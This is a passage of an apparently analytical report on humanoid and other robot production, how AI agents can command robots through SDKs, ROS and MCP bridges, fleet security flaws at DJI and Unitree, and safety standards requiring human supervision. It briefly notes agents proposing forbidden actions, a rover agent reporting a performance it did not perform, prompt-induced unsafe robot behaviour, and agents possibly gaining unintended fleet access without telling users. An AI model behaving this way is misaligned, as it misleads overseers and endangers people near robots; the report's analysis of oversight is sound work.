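| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months | Various, with a recent surge in military use |

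Industrial robots, unlike other types of robot, have a good count of units in service. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, and the number in service grew by 9% to five million. That is an increase of about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 older robots must have left service. China accounted for 59% of the installations. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is slow growth compared with any other type of robot.

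For robots outside factories, the International Federation of Robotics counts annual sales. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Adding up several years of sales to estimate how many robots are in service would be unsafe, because the federation has described its service-robot figures as sample data and strongly discouraged comparisons between different years' reports.

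### Rival counts of humanoids

Estimates of the number of humanoid robots for 2025 range from 7,000 to more than 18,000. The lowest, from the International Federation of Robotics, covers only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres that are meant for work beyond research and entertainment. It therefore excludes one of the best-selling models, Unitree's G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipments, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives more than 18,000.

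Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) agrees with Epoch's total, but counts installations. It attributes nearly 5% of them, or just under 800 robots, to Tesla, whereas Omdia puts Tesla's shipments at a few hundred at most. Robots that a maker keeps for its own factories could count as installed but not shipped, which may explain part of the difference.

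The counts for the first half of 2026 also differ. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports Smart Analytics Global's estimate, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's. Counterpoint Research (2026) published a third. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the highest figure, which comes from a Chinese industry alliance and covers only Chinese makers.

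| Who counted | Shipments, first half of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Doubling time this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | +272% | 6.3 months |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Nearly +300% | 6 months |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | +432% | 5 months |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Not given | Not known |

The highest count is more than 50% above the lowest, so no single count is reliable to within a few thousand robots. The growth rates agree much more closely.

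### Testing the six-month doubling

A six-month doubling time means that output quadruples each year. Starting from Epoch's 16,000 humanoids in 2025, the trend predicts:

output in 2026 = 16,000 × 2^(12/6) = 64,000

Because output rises through the year, less than three quarters of that total should come in the first nine months. If growth is steady, the share is (4^0.75 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 61%, which gives 39,000 robots by the end of September.

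Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's tracker recorded more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments worldwide in the third quarter. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts the total for the year so far above 38,000. The trend has held almost exactly, although this compares production in one year with shipments in the next, and another firm's count would have given a different result.

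Growth within 2026 looks somewhat slower. Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half and rose to 16,000 in the third quarter, a pace that doubles shipments in about eight months. To reach 64,000 for the year, makers would have to ship 26,000 humanoids in the last quarter. If they ship only as many as in the third quarter, the year's total will be about 54,000, and the doubling time since 2025 will be just under seven months.

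AgiBot, the largest maker, has not contributed to the recent growth. HumanoidMegaHub reports that its share fell from 43% in the first half of the year to 28.8% in the third quarter. That is about 4,600 robots, slightly below its quarterly average earlier in the year. AgiBot had told China Daily that it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. By Counterpoint's figures, it had shipped about 14,000 humanoids after nine months, so it will almost certainly miss that target unless the target includes many robots of other kinds.

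Outside forecasters, by contrast, set their estimates too low. In April, the research firm TrendForce predicted that China's humanoid robot output would rise 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. In June, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley's forecast for China was about 28,000 sales for the whole year. Chinese makers had very probably passed both figures by September.

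Even so, Denain and Rivière consider the trend a poor guide to the long term. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and purchases so far are weak evidence of demand for useful work. IDC forecasts 510,000 shipments in 2030, which would mean the doubling time lengthens to about a year.

### Who buys humanoids, and for what

More than 60% of the humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, for example in shops and unstaffed pharmacies. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehousing (5%) combined.

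In China, companies rent out AgiBot's small X2 for performances. Unitree sells its G1 mainly for research and education, and some of Leju Robotics' humanoids work in centres that make recordings for training other robots. UBTECH sells mostly to car and electronics factories and has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series to 5,000. Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that deal with the public in parks, shops and other venues.

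Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, attributes more than 70% of shipments in the first half to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier (TechNode (2026)). Most of the disagreement probably comes from the labels, since a robot rented to dance at a shop opening could count as either commercial or entertainment. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging how many humanoids do physical work.

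Even the 4,000 is an upper limit, because it includes pilots and robots that need frequent help. The International Federation of Robotics says most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation. In January, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and car making to account for 72% of installations in 2027. To reach that, their share would have to quadruple within about a year and a half.

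Chinese customers made up more than 85% of demand in Smart Analytics Global's count, which leaves fewer than 3,000 humanoids for the rest of the world in the first half of 2026.

### What wars suggest about faster growth

Denain and Rivière also asked how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged. They started with cases in which a war or another shock had forced manufacturers to expand, and compared the growth in annual output before and after each shock.

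| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

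Denain and Rivière took 1.4 to 2.2 as the typical acceleration, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. For quadrupeds, a ten-month doubling time multiplies output by 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give five to eight months, and 10 to 16 months for the mature types.

These comparisons could overstate or understate how fast robot production can grow. Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, but governments would be unlikely to use that authority for household robots. New industries can also be slow to build, as synthetic rubber took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with government capital and wartime urgency. But a robot that replaced manual workers could attract far more money than any product in the table.

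### Factories

A surge in demand cannot raise output much until new production lines open. A factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build and can take as little as 6 to 9. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in 8 months. Building a factory in Western countries typically takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months.

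Denain and Rivière used RoboFab, Agility's factory for Digit, to estimate how much floor space humanoid production would need. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Assuming it could reach 60% of that target, they calculated an output of 0.09 robots per square foot per year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would also take 40,000 builders and 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

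RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, far below the target used in the calculation. The result is still plausible because car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year.

### The gearbox ceiling

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation a joint needs. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of these gearboxes.

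Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year, the type that carries the load in joints such as the thighs. Denain and Rivière assume six per humanoid:

maximum humanoids per year = 3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000

Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, would also limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, since two million are made annually and each robot needs four. Strain wave reducers, which fit into tight spaces such as wrists, would allow a million. Of the other parts, torque sensors and high-resolution encoders have the lowest limits, at 1.25 million humanoids each.

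The limit of 500,000 humanoids a year is about 30 times the output of 2025. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that level during 2028. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into humanoids. Quadrupeds need four planetary reducers each, and Denain and Rivière project that, on current trends, makers will be producing 500,000 quadrupeds and 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Together these would need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, slightly more than current output.

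Better hands could also tighten the limit on production. Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers adopted similar designs, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Such hands are often unnecessary for warehouse work, and Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers.

Suppliers can also expand. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, whereas computer chips need nanometres, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily in reducers. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

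### A surge in demand and the end of 2030

In their main scenario, the surge arrives at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 then goes into building factories, which leaves about two years of fast growth for humanoids and quadrupeds. The figures below are annual production rates at the end of 2030.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual luck or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
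| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Denain and Rivière's starting point for humanoids seems reasonable. They assumed that by the end of 2027 production would be running at 200,000 a year, with the doubling time having lengthened to about nine months. Production in the third quarter of 2026 already corresponds to 64,000 a year, and doubling every ten months from there would bring it to 200,000 by the end of 2027.

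Demand is a much bigger assumption. The scenario supposes that robots become so useful that money stops being a constraint, but current sales figures don't show that this will happen by 2027. Smart Analytics Global and IDC, whose forecasts don't include a surge, both expect about 500,000 humanoids in 2030, a third of the scenario's lowest figure.

Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion, and that robots do not yet build robots. Robotic arms already help make other robots, and Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure plan production lines that use robots. But humanoids could speed up construction and parts manufacturing only once many capable ones were in service, so Denain and Rivière expect this effect after the first few waves of production. If it came sooner, their figures would be too low.

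### What the count means for agents

A company can copy a program to every compatible robot in a day, but adding robots requires building them. If software able to do any manual job had arrived at the end of September 2026, it could have run on at most about 59,000 humanoids. Makers had shipped about 54,000 since the start of 2025, and the earlier trend suggests about 5,000 before that. If all of them still worked, ran 20 hours a day and matched a person's speed, they would do the work of about 210,000 people with 40-hour weeks. Billions of people do physical work, so agents using humanoids could have replaced only a tiny fraction of human labour.

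The limit would last for years. Even if production reached ten million humanoids a year, near the top of the plausible range for 2030, each year's output would add the labour of about 35 million people on the same generous assumptions.

Other machines loosen the limit because many tasks do not need a human-shaped robot. GPT-6 Astra has already steered a cheap robot arm without a policy trained for it, so better software could turn some existing arms into general-purpose robots. If owners fitted cameras and suitable grippers to just 1% of the five million industrial robots and gave agents access to the controls, agents would gain about 50,000 arms. That is nearly as many as the humanoids shipped since the start of 2025, and it would not require any new reducers.

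Refitting an arm requires a person, though, and the owner usually loses some production. Epoch AI gives the example of a robot in a pharmaceutical plant that moves vials between fixed positions. Such an arm may have no camera, its gripper is suited to vials, and it can reach only objects near its base.

Small mobile robots are easier to obtain. An entry-level quadruped costs about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics' version, and the Chinese company Noetix sells a humanoid, Bumi, for even less. Noetix designed Bumi for conversation and movement rather than work, and a basic quadruped has no hands, but either could carry a camera through a building. Drones can do the same in larger numbers. Ukraine's manufacturers started in small workshops and went on to make more than two million a year. The shortage of robots would therefore restrict an agent much less if it needed to look around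 a place than if it needed to unload a lorry.

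## Who can send commands to a robot or a fleet

An AI agent can command a robot that its user owns with fairly little setup, if the maker sells a version that accepts outside programs. Large fleets are harder for outsiders to reach because the provider decides which requests its robots carry out. Security flaws have sometimes let outsiders in anyway. In early 2026, for example, a man trying to steer his own robot vacuum gained access to nearly 7,000 others.

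### Robots open to programming

Some robot makers publish a software development kit (SDK), a set of functions that an owner's programs can use to command the robot. Unitree's *SDK Introduction* describes one for the G1 humanoid that covers basic motor control and higher-level movement. An agent could use it to command single joints or to tell the robot's own controller to walk. Anthropic's tests suggest that most models would do much better using the controller than commanding joints directly.

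The cheapest G1 does not accept such programs. Manuals.plus' *Unitree G1*, a guide for owners, says the standard model has no SDK access and refers programmers to the EDU version. Top 3D Shop, a reseller, lists the basic model at $21,500 and EDU models from $42,435 in *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics*. At these prices, a G1 that an agent can command costs nearly twice as much, though some of the extra money buys computing power. MIT recorded a quote of $60,000 for the G1 EDU it bought in December 2025.

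Unitree's Go2 robot dog seems to follow the same pattern, since a reply in the forum thread *Unitree Go2 Edu* names the EDU version as the one with the SDK. Instructions from the University of Southampton explain how a program can trigger the Go2's preset actions, such as sitting and jumping. One preset locks every joint and can serve as an emergency stop.

Software enforces the limits on cheaper models, so people with enough skill can sometimes remove them, though an ordinary owner could not count on doing so. Three researchers unlocked movements that Unitree forbids on consumer models such as the G1 AIR, according to the schedule of a Chaos Computer Club hacker conference in December 2025.

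### Bridges between agents and robots

A manufacturer's software kit usually works only with its own robots. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a free, open-source framework, provides a common structure for software on many different robots. Programs on a ROS robot exchange messages through named channels, so one program might publish camera images while another waits for speed commands. A bridge carries these messages to and from software elsewhere, so a language model can read the sensors and send commands.

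*ROS MCP Server*, updated in September 2026, connects Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models to ROS robots through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call tools. The owner adds one bridge component and doesn't change the robot's existing code. In one of the project's demonstrations, Claude had only the technician manuals for a production industrial robot and one request to test its gripper. It worked out the robot's custom commands, ran tests, found an anomaly and reported the cause. If other factories allowed such connections, agents could reach some of the five million industrial robots in service, though many may not run ROS.

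*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connects ROS robots to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running AI agents. The experiments used a small wheeled robot, a Go2 and a G1. A discovery program lists each robot's sensors and commands for the agent, which uses them through eight tools. Switching language models means changing one setting, and switching robots requires no change to ROSClaw's own code.

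The researchers first decided what the agent could do. A movement command reached the wheeled robot only if it met two conditions:

|speed| ≤ 1.0 metres per second and |turning rate| ≤ 1.5 radians per second (about 86 degrees)

ROSClaw rejected commands that exceeded a speed limit and returned the reason so that the model could try again. The agent could drive, set navigation goals and read sensors, but the researchers blocked it from changing the robot's settings. An emergency stop worked regardless of what the agent did, and a log recorded every attempt, including the rejected ones.

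A speed limit does not prevent all accidents. ROSClaw's limit would have allowed the command that sent a robot dog toward a table in Anthropic's Project Fetch, because the command's speed was exactly one metre per second. ROSClaw also has an optional guard that refuses forward movement within 0.35 metres of an obstacle. But the robot started farther away than that, so the guard would have helped only if it had checked the distance again during the walk. Cardenas and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding collisions takes additional safety layers.

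Models also differ in how often they propose forbidden actions. Cardenas and colleagues gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same robot, instructions and rules. The highest rate of forbidden proposals was 4.8 times the lowest. An owner who switches models could therefore end up with an agent that proposes such actions far more often, which would be dangerous if nobody had set limits to block them.

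*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You* (2026) describes a humanoid that a language model controls through MCP tools for walking, gestures and hand movements. Each tool accepts a speed setting. The model can look up the active safety limits, and a separate system logs whether it complies with them.

The agent does not have to be near the robot. Cardenas and colleagues put the delay of a remote connection at 20 to 100 milliseconds and the model's response time at one to three seconds. Matthieu's *AgenticROS* supports an agent on a cloud server and a robot behind an ordinary router. One command starts its installation wizard. In the forum thread *Working on a New AgenticROS Physical AI ROS Robot*, a reader asked whether anything independent of the agent could block a movement if the robot was tilting or an obstacle was in its way. AgenticROS has an emergency stop that bypasses the AI, but a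 person has to notice the problem and use it.

An OpenClaw add-on, or skill, for the Unitree G1 lets people command the robot from a chat app. Humanoid Guide's *OpenClaw Connects AI Agents to Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot* gives "forward 1m" and "turn left 45" as examples, and the robot can send camera images back to the chat. An optional navigation package adds path planning and obstacle avoidance. With these commands, an agent could look around a building but couldn't do chores. Humanoid Guide gives the G1's price as $16,000, but the skill presumably requires the more expensive EDU version.

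OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, gives users some warning about such add-ons. Its listing for *ROS Skill*, a general ROS add-on, has a label that recommends a review because of "sensitive or high-impact capabilities". The listing also includes the command that installs the add-on.

### Agents that call a trained policy

In Amazon's Strands Robots, an AI agent sends the commands and a trained policy controls the robot's movements. The agent can tell the robot to carry out an instruction, start a task in the background, check its progress or stop it, according to Strands Agents' documentation, *Robots*. Given the instruction "pick up the red block", a policy such as NVIDIA's GR00T chooses the movements from camera images. By default, the robot makes 50 movements a second, and the policy uses new images after every eight, or about six times a second.

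Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Labs* describes its robot software as experimental and demonstrates it on a small SO-101 arm. The software's stop command is one of the agent's own tools, so an owner who wants a stop that works when the agent misbehaves has to add a separate one.

AWS's Sandhya Subramani explained in a 2026 talk that an agent can choose among a robot's skills but can't supply a missing one. The summary of her live demonstration, *Tell the Robot What You Want* (Subramani, 2026), describes a rover that took requests over a mobile connection and fell several times. When she asked it to do something complex, it announced a signature performance and then only turned off its headlights. An agent's report that it has finished a task is therefore poor evidence that the robot has moved.

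The startup Waddle Labs offers an interface for robot arms in which agents write the control programs. Extruct AI, which profiles companies, reports that the agents split a request into steps, call vision-language-action models and check the results, producing a working policy in about 20 minutes. That would be much faster than collecting demonstrations, but a fast setup doesn't show how often the arm succeeds.

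| Route | What an agent can do | What a person must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's SDK | Command single joints or whole-body movements | Buy a version with SDK access and connect a computer |
| ROS bridge | Read sensors, drive, and call the robot's existing skills | Install the bridge and set limits |
| OpenClaw skill for the G1 | Walk, turn and return camera images | Install the skill and link a chat account |
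| Strands Robots | Start, monitor and stop a trained policy | Connect the arm and cameras, and supply a policy trained for them |
| Waddle Labs | Write, run and check programs for an arm | Install an arm and connect it to the service |

Somebody also has to charge the robot, clear a space around it and put the right objects within reach.

### Fleets and rented robots

The provider of a commercial fleet normally stands between the customer's software and the robots, as Agility does at GXO.

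InLoop Robotics, a Y Combinator-backed startup, offers a similar arrangement for robot arms. The customer picks a task, such as packing, and pays a flat monthly fee. Within weeks, InLoop installs an arm trained for that task. When the arm can't handle a situation, a remote operator takes control. The customer's agent could send more boxes to the arm, but it couldn't have the arm do a different job without asking InLoop.

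Short rentals offer more freedom, but they come with staff. AgiBot launched its Sharebot rental service in December 2025, with humanoids from 3,500 yuan (about $517) a day. That price includes shipping and a person who helps program and control the robot on site, according to PYMNTS's *Consumers Won’t Buy Robots. They’ll Rent Them*. Sharebot took more than 5,500 orders in three months. Koetsier's *You Can Now Rent This Robot For $1,000 Per Day* reports a higher price and says that AgiBot delivers, sets up and supports the robots. An AI agent with a budget might be able to place the order, but AgiBot's operator would then be on site as a human intermediary between the agent and the robot.

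BlockEden.xyz's *Virtuals Protocol + BitRobot* (2026) claims that an AI agent has already paid for a humanoid arm to pick up a coffee cup with no person involved. Virtuals Protocol hosts AI agents that trade and pay with cryptocurrency, and in early 2026 it connected more than 17,000 of them to BitRobot, a network of robots. The post is promotional, and the 17,000 agents are only possible customers for the robots. Even if the story is accurate, it shows only that a payment can start a movement, since somebody had presumably installed the arm and put the cup within its reach.

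PlaiPin, a company that worked on ROSClaw, advertises that users of its *RosClaw* can "lease" any robot in its global portal and command it by chat message. PlaiPin was still rebuilding the project and had not published a price or the number of robots available, so the offer is weak evidence of a working market.

The best-documented rentals therefore still involve people, and there is little documentation for the services said to work without them. Delivery robots may come closer to working without people, because an agent that bought a meal through an ordinary customer account could set one moving without anyone relaying its request. But the agent could choose only the meal and the address, restaurant staff would load the food, and remote staff might help the robot on the way.

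### DJI's exposed vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the man, Azdoufal, could reach live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data. The robots' internet addresses also revealed roughly where they were. Azdoufal did not exploit the access and told The Verge about it, which then contacted DJI.

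Some reports put the total above 10,000. TechSpot counts about 6,700 vacuums and several thousand portable power stations, and the power stations explain most of the difference. Popular Science reproduces a social media post that describes control over the movement of more than 10,000 robots, but that number probably includes the power stations.

DJI released updates on 8 and 10 February that required no action from owners. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and saw no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DroneXL (2026) confirms that DJI paid Azdoufal but questions its claim to have fully resolved the issues. DJI also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds, so such certifications are weak evidence that strangers can't reach a robot.

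Azdoufal's access was mainly a privacy risk because a vacuum can't pick anything up. The case is still useful for judging agents because he was only trying to control his own robot. An agent given the same harmless request could gain the same access by accident, and its user might not find out unless the agent reported it. Buying 7,000 Romos at about $2,000 each would have cost about $14 million.

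### Flaws in Unitree robots

Researchers have reported a series of serious flaws in Unitree's robots since 2025.

| Reported | Robots affected | What an intruder could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Go1 robot dogs with a preinstalled remote service | Locate the robots and watch their cameras; sometimes take full control | Unitree shut down the service |
| September 2025 | Go2 and B2 dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids within wireless range | Take full control, then use one robot to take over others nearby | Unitree said on 29 September that most fixes were complete and updates would follow |
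| February 2026 | Apparently all of Unitree's current products | Alter software updates that the robot would then trust | Still open on 26 February |
| August 2026 | G1 humanoids | Spy, disable collision detection, walk the robot away, and take over others nearby | Unitree closed a cloud flaw in July; no confirmed fix for the rest by 28 August |

The April report came from Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who tested the flaw on each other's robots. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point. The researchers could not tell whether Unitree had created the access deliberately or through carelessness. Unitree replied that its newer models had a more secure version, but in September the two researchers disclosed a way to take full control of them.

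They had first contacted Unitree about the second flaw in May 2025 and published it after the company stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing. Separately, in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found critical weaknesses in a production humanoid. He also told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree robots sent data to servers in China without users being told.

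The broadest claim is in the Chaos Computer Club's programme, which says the researchers who unlocked the G1 AIR's forbidden movements also reported a cloud flaw that let them take over any internet-connected G1. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442*, a US government vulnerability record, covers the February 2026 problem with software updates.

By the summer of 2026, Unitree was responding better. Olivier Laflamme, who found the August flaws, praised the company's cooperation, and it paid him $5,000. He tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) could not confirm any firmware release that fixed the remaining problems. Unlike a server fix, which protects every robot at once, a firmware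 fix has to be installed on each machine.

These reports show what researchers could do with a few robots. They don't establish that criminals have used the flaws or that other makers' robots are safer. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. Studies have also found that people can use prompts to make robots driven by language models act unsafely, so an intruder may not need a software flaw.

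### Access for one robot and for a whole fleet

This evidence is mainly about access, which is often the easiest of the three conditions to meet for a single robot that the user owns, because the owner can install a bridge and give the agent standing permission without asking anyone else. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, quickly gained control of a Go2 but couldn't make it fetch the ball. In such cases, the robot's reliability limits the agent much more than access does.

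For a large fleet, access is usually the hardest condition for an outsider to meet, even if the robots work well. The provider already has access and could put thousands of robots under an agent's command with one decision, by connecting the agent to its own control software. Amazon has already done this with DeepFleet for the narrow job of directing warehouse traffic.

The type of access also affects oversight. A provider can suspend an account when its staff notice strange orders, while an owner who has left an agent running at home may be the only person able to notice them. A flaw in a provider's servers can give someone unauthorized access to the whole fleet until somebody finds and fixes it.

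## Safety standards and laws on supervising robots

Safety rules can keep a person involved even when an agent has access to a robot that works well. From 20 January 2027, the EU will require many autonomous mobile machines to have a remote supervisory function, with a person as the supervisor. But most robot rules cover the machine, its surroundings and the means of stopping it, and do not specify whether a person or a program chooses its tasks.

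### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The usual emergency stop on a fixed arm cuts power to the motors at once (a Category 0 stop), and brakes hold the arm in place. A walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so the same stop makes it fall. *Beyond the Collision*, a supplier's article in Machine Design, warns that the fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that led someone to press the button.

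A rough calculation shows how hard the fall could be. If a robot of height L toppled stiffly, like a plank, its head would hit the floor at this speed:

speed = √(3 × 9.81 × L)

If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled over, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot with limp joints would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still injure someone standing next to it.

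The alternative is to keep the power on until the robot has stopped walking and knelt or sat down, then cut it. This works only if the motors, sensors and balance software still function, and a fault in one of them may be why somebody pressed the button. The maker therefore has to show that the whole balance system is reliable enough to count as safety equipment, which is much harder than testing a power switch.

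As Agility's chief product officer, Melonee Wise told a trade-show audience that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red stop button, Tech Briefs reported. Humanoids have since begun to leave their safety cages, but proving they are safe is harder, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026).

### The standard for industrial robots

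ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its installation at a site. ISO revised both in 2025, and Part 2 grew from 72 to 223 pages, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

Part 1 requires a robot to have a mode selector that staff can lock in each position, for instance with a key. Each position must allow only one way of controlling the robot. According to ANSI, access codes can replace the key. A remote program should therefore be unable to start an arm that a technician has locked in manual mode.

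Part 2 of ISO 10218 now has clauses on cybersecurity and on "Local control, remote control, and single point-of-control", according to IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls. Single point of control means that only one source at a time can start the robot's movements. That source can be a program, and in many factories the plant's software already starts each cycle. ISO 10218 would therefore probably not stop a factory from letting an agent choose the next job in automatic mode, though the site would still need its guards, stop buttons and risk assessment.

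The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adds a third part on the duties of companies that use robots, which the ISO standard does not cover. The trade body A3 developed Part 3 with American and Canadian experts, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. Part 3 deals with keeping a robot cell safe once it is running (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), so the operating company has these duties whatever software directs the robots.

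These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots. But employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and an inspector can cite an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised.

Buyers can set stricter rules than the law does. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires an approved risk assessment before work begins and trained operators who continually monitor for hazards. Nobody may enter the risk zone until the robot is in emergency stop or has no power. An AI agent could send commands to a robot at such a site, but the site's rules would still require a person to keep watch. Insurers can have a similar effect by making compliance with a standard a condition of cover.

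### The gap for humanoids

None of three existing ISO standards fully covers a humanoid walking through a warehouse. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO gave these reasons when it proposed ISO 25785-1, a new standard for balancing robots.

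In June 2026, ISO still listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft, a stage at which experts comment on the text. The German standards body DIN started a project in March to adopt it in Europe. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a guide for Robot Magazine reviewed five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none of which ISO had published at the time.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes or shops. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Its examples of such control involve human operators, so it would probably cover a humanoid steered by an AI agent but not one steered by a person in a headset. A separate Part 2 will deal with installing these robots at a site. Until that is published, warehouse managers will lack the kind of installation guidance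 that exists for fixed arms, even if ISO has already published Part 1.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity and standards. A study group at the engineering association IEEE published *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), which has a chapter on stability. It is a framework for writing standards, so makers cannot certify robots against it.

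### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding law. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, but sellers may keep supplying machines that makers lawfully placed on the market before then.

The regulation sets requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Depending on the risk, such a machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor, whom the regulation defines as "a person". The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

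The supervisor may use the remote controls only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The controls may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational.

The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives orders. Stopping distance explains why a remote person is a poor substitute for sensors on the robot:

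distance = speed × (signal delay + reaction time) + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a wheeled robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If the signal delay is half a second and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the robot travels about 4.1 metres before it stops. If an onboard sensor triggers the brakes within a tenth of a second instead, the robot travels about 1.3 metres.

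An agent could not be the supervisor under these rules, but it could still choose the machine's tasks. A machine in automatic mode may start without human intervention if this causes no hazard, and the regulation does not require a person to approve each task. It also does not require the supervisor to be a named individual, limit the number of machines per supervisor or set a response time. It describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor does not have to watch all the time.

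Agents may be restricted more by the requirement that a robot with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. These limits are easy to define for a robot that moves totes. If the maker of a general-purpose robot defines its task broadly enough to include any errand an agent might request, the maker must also assess the risks of all those errands, including foreseeable misuse.

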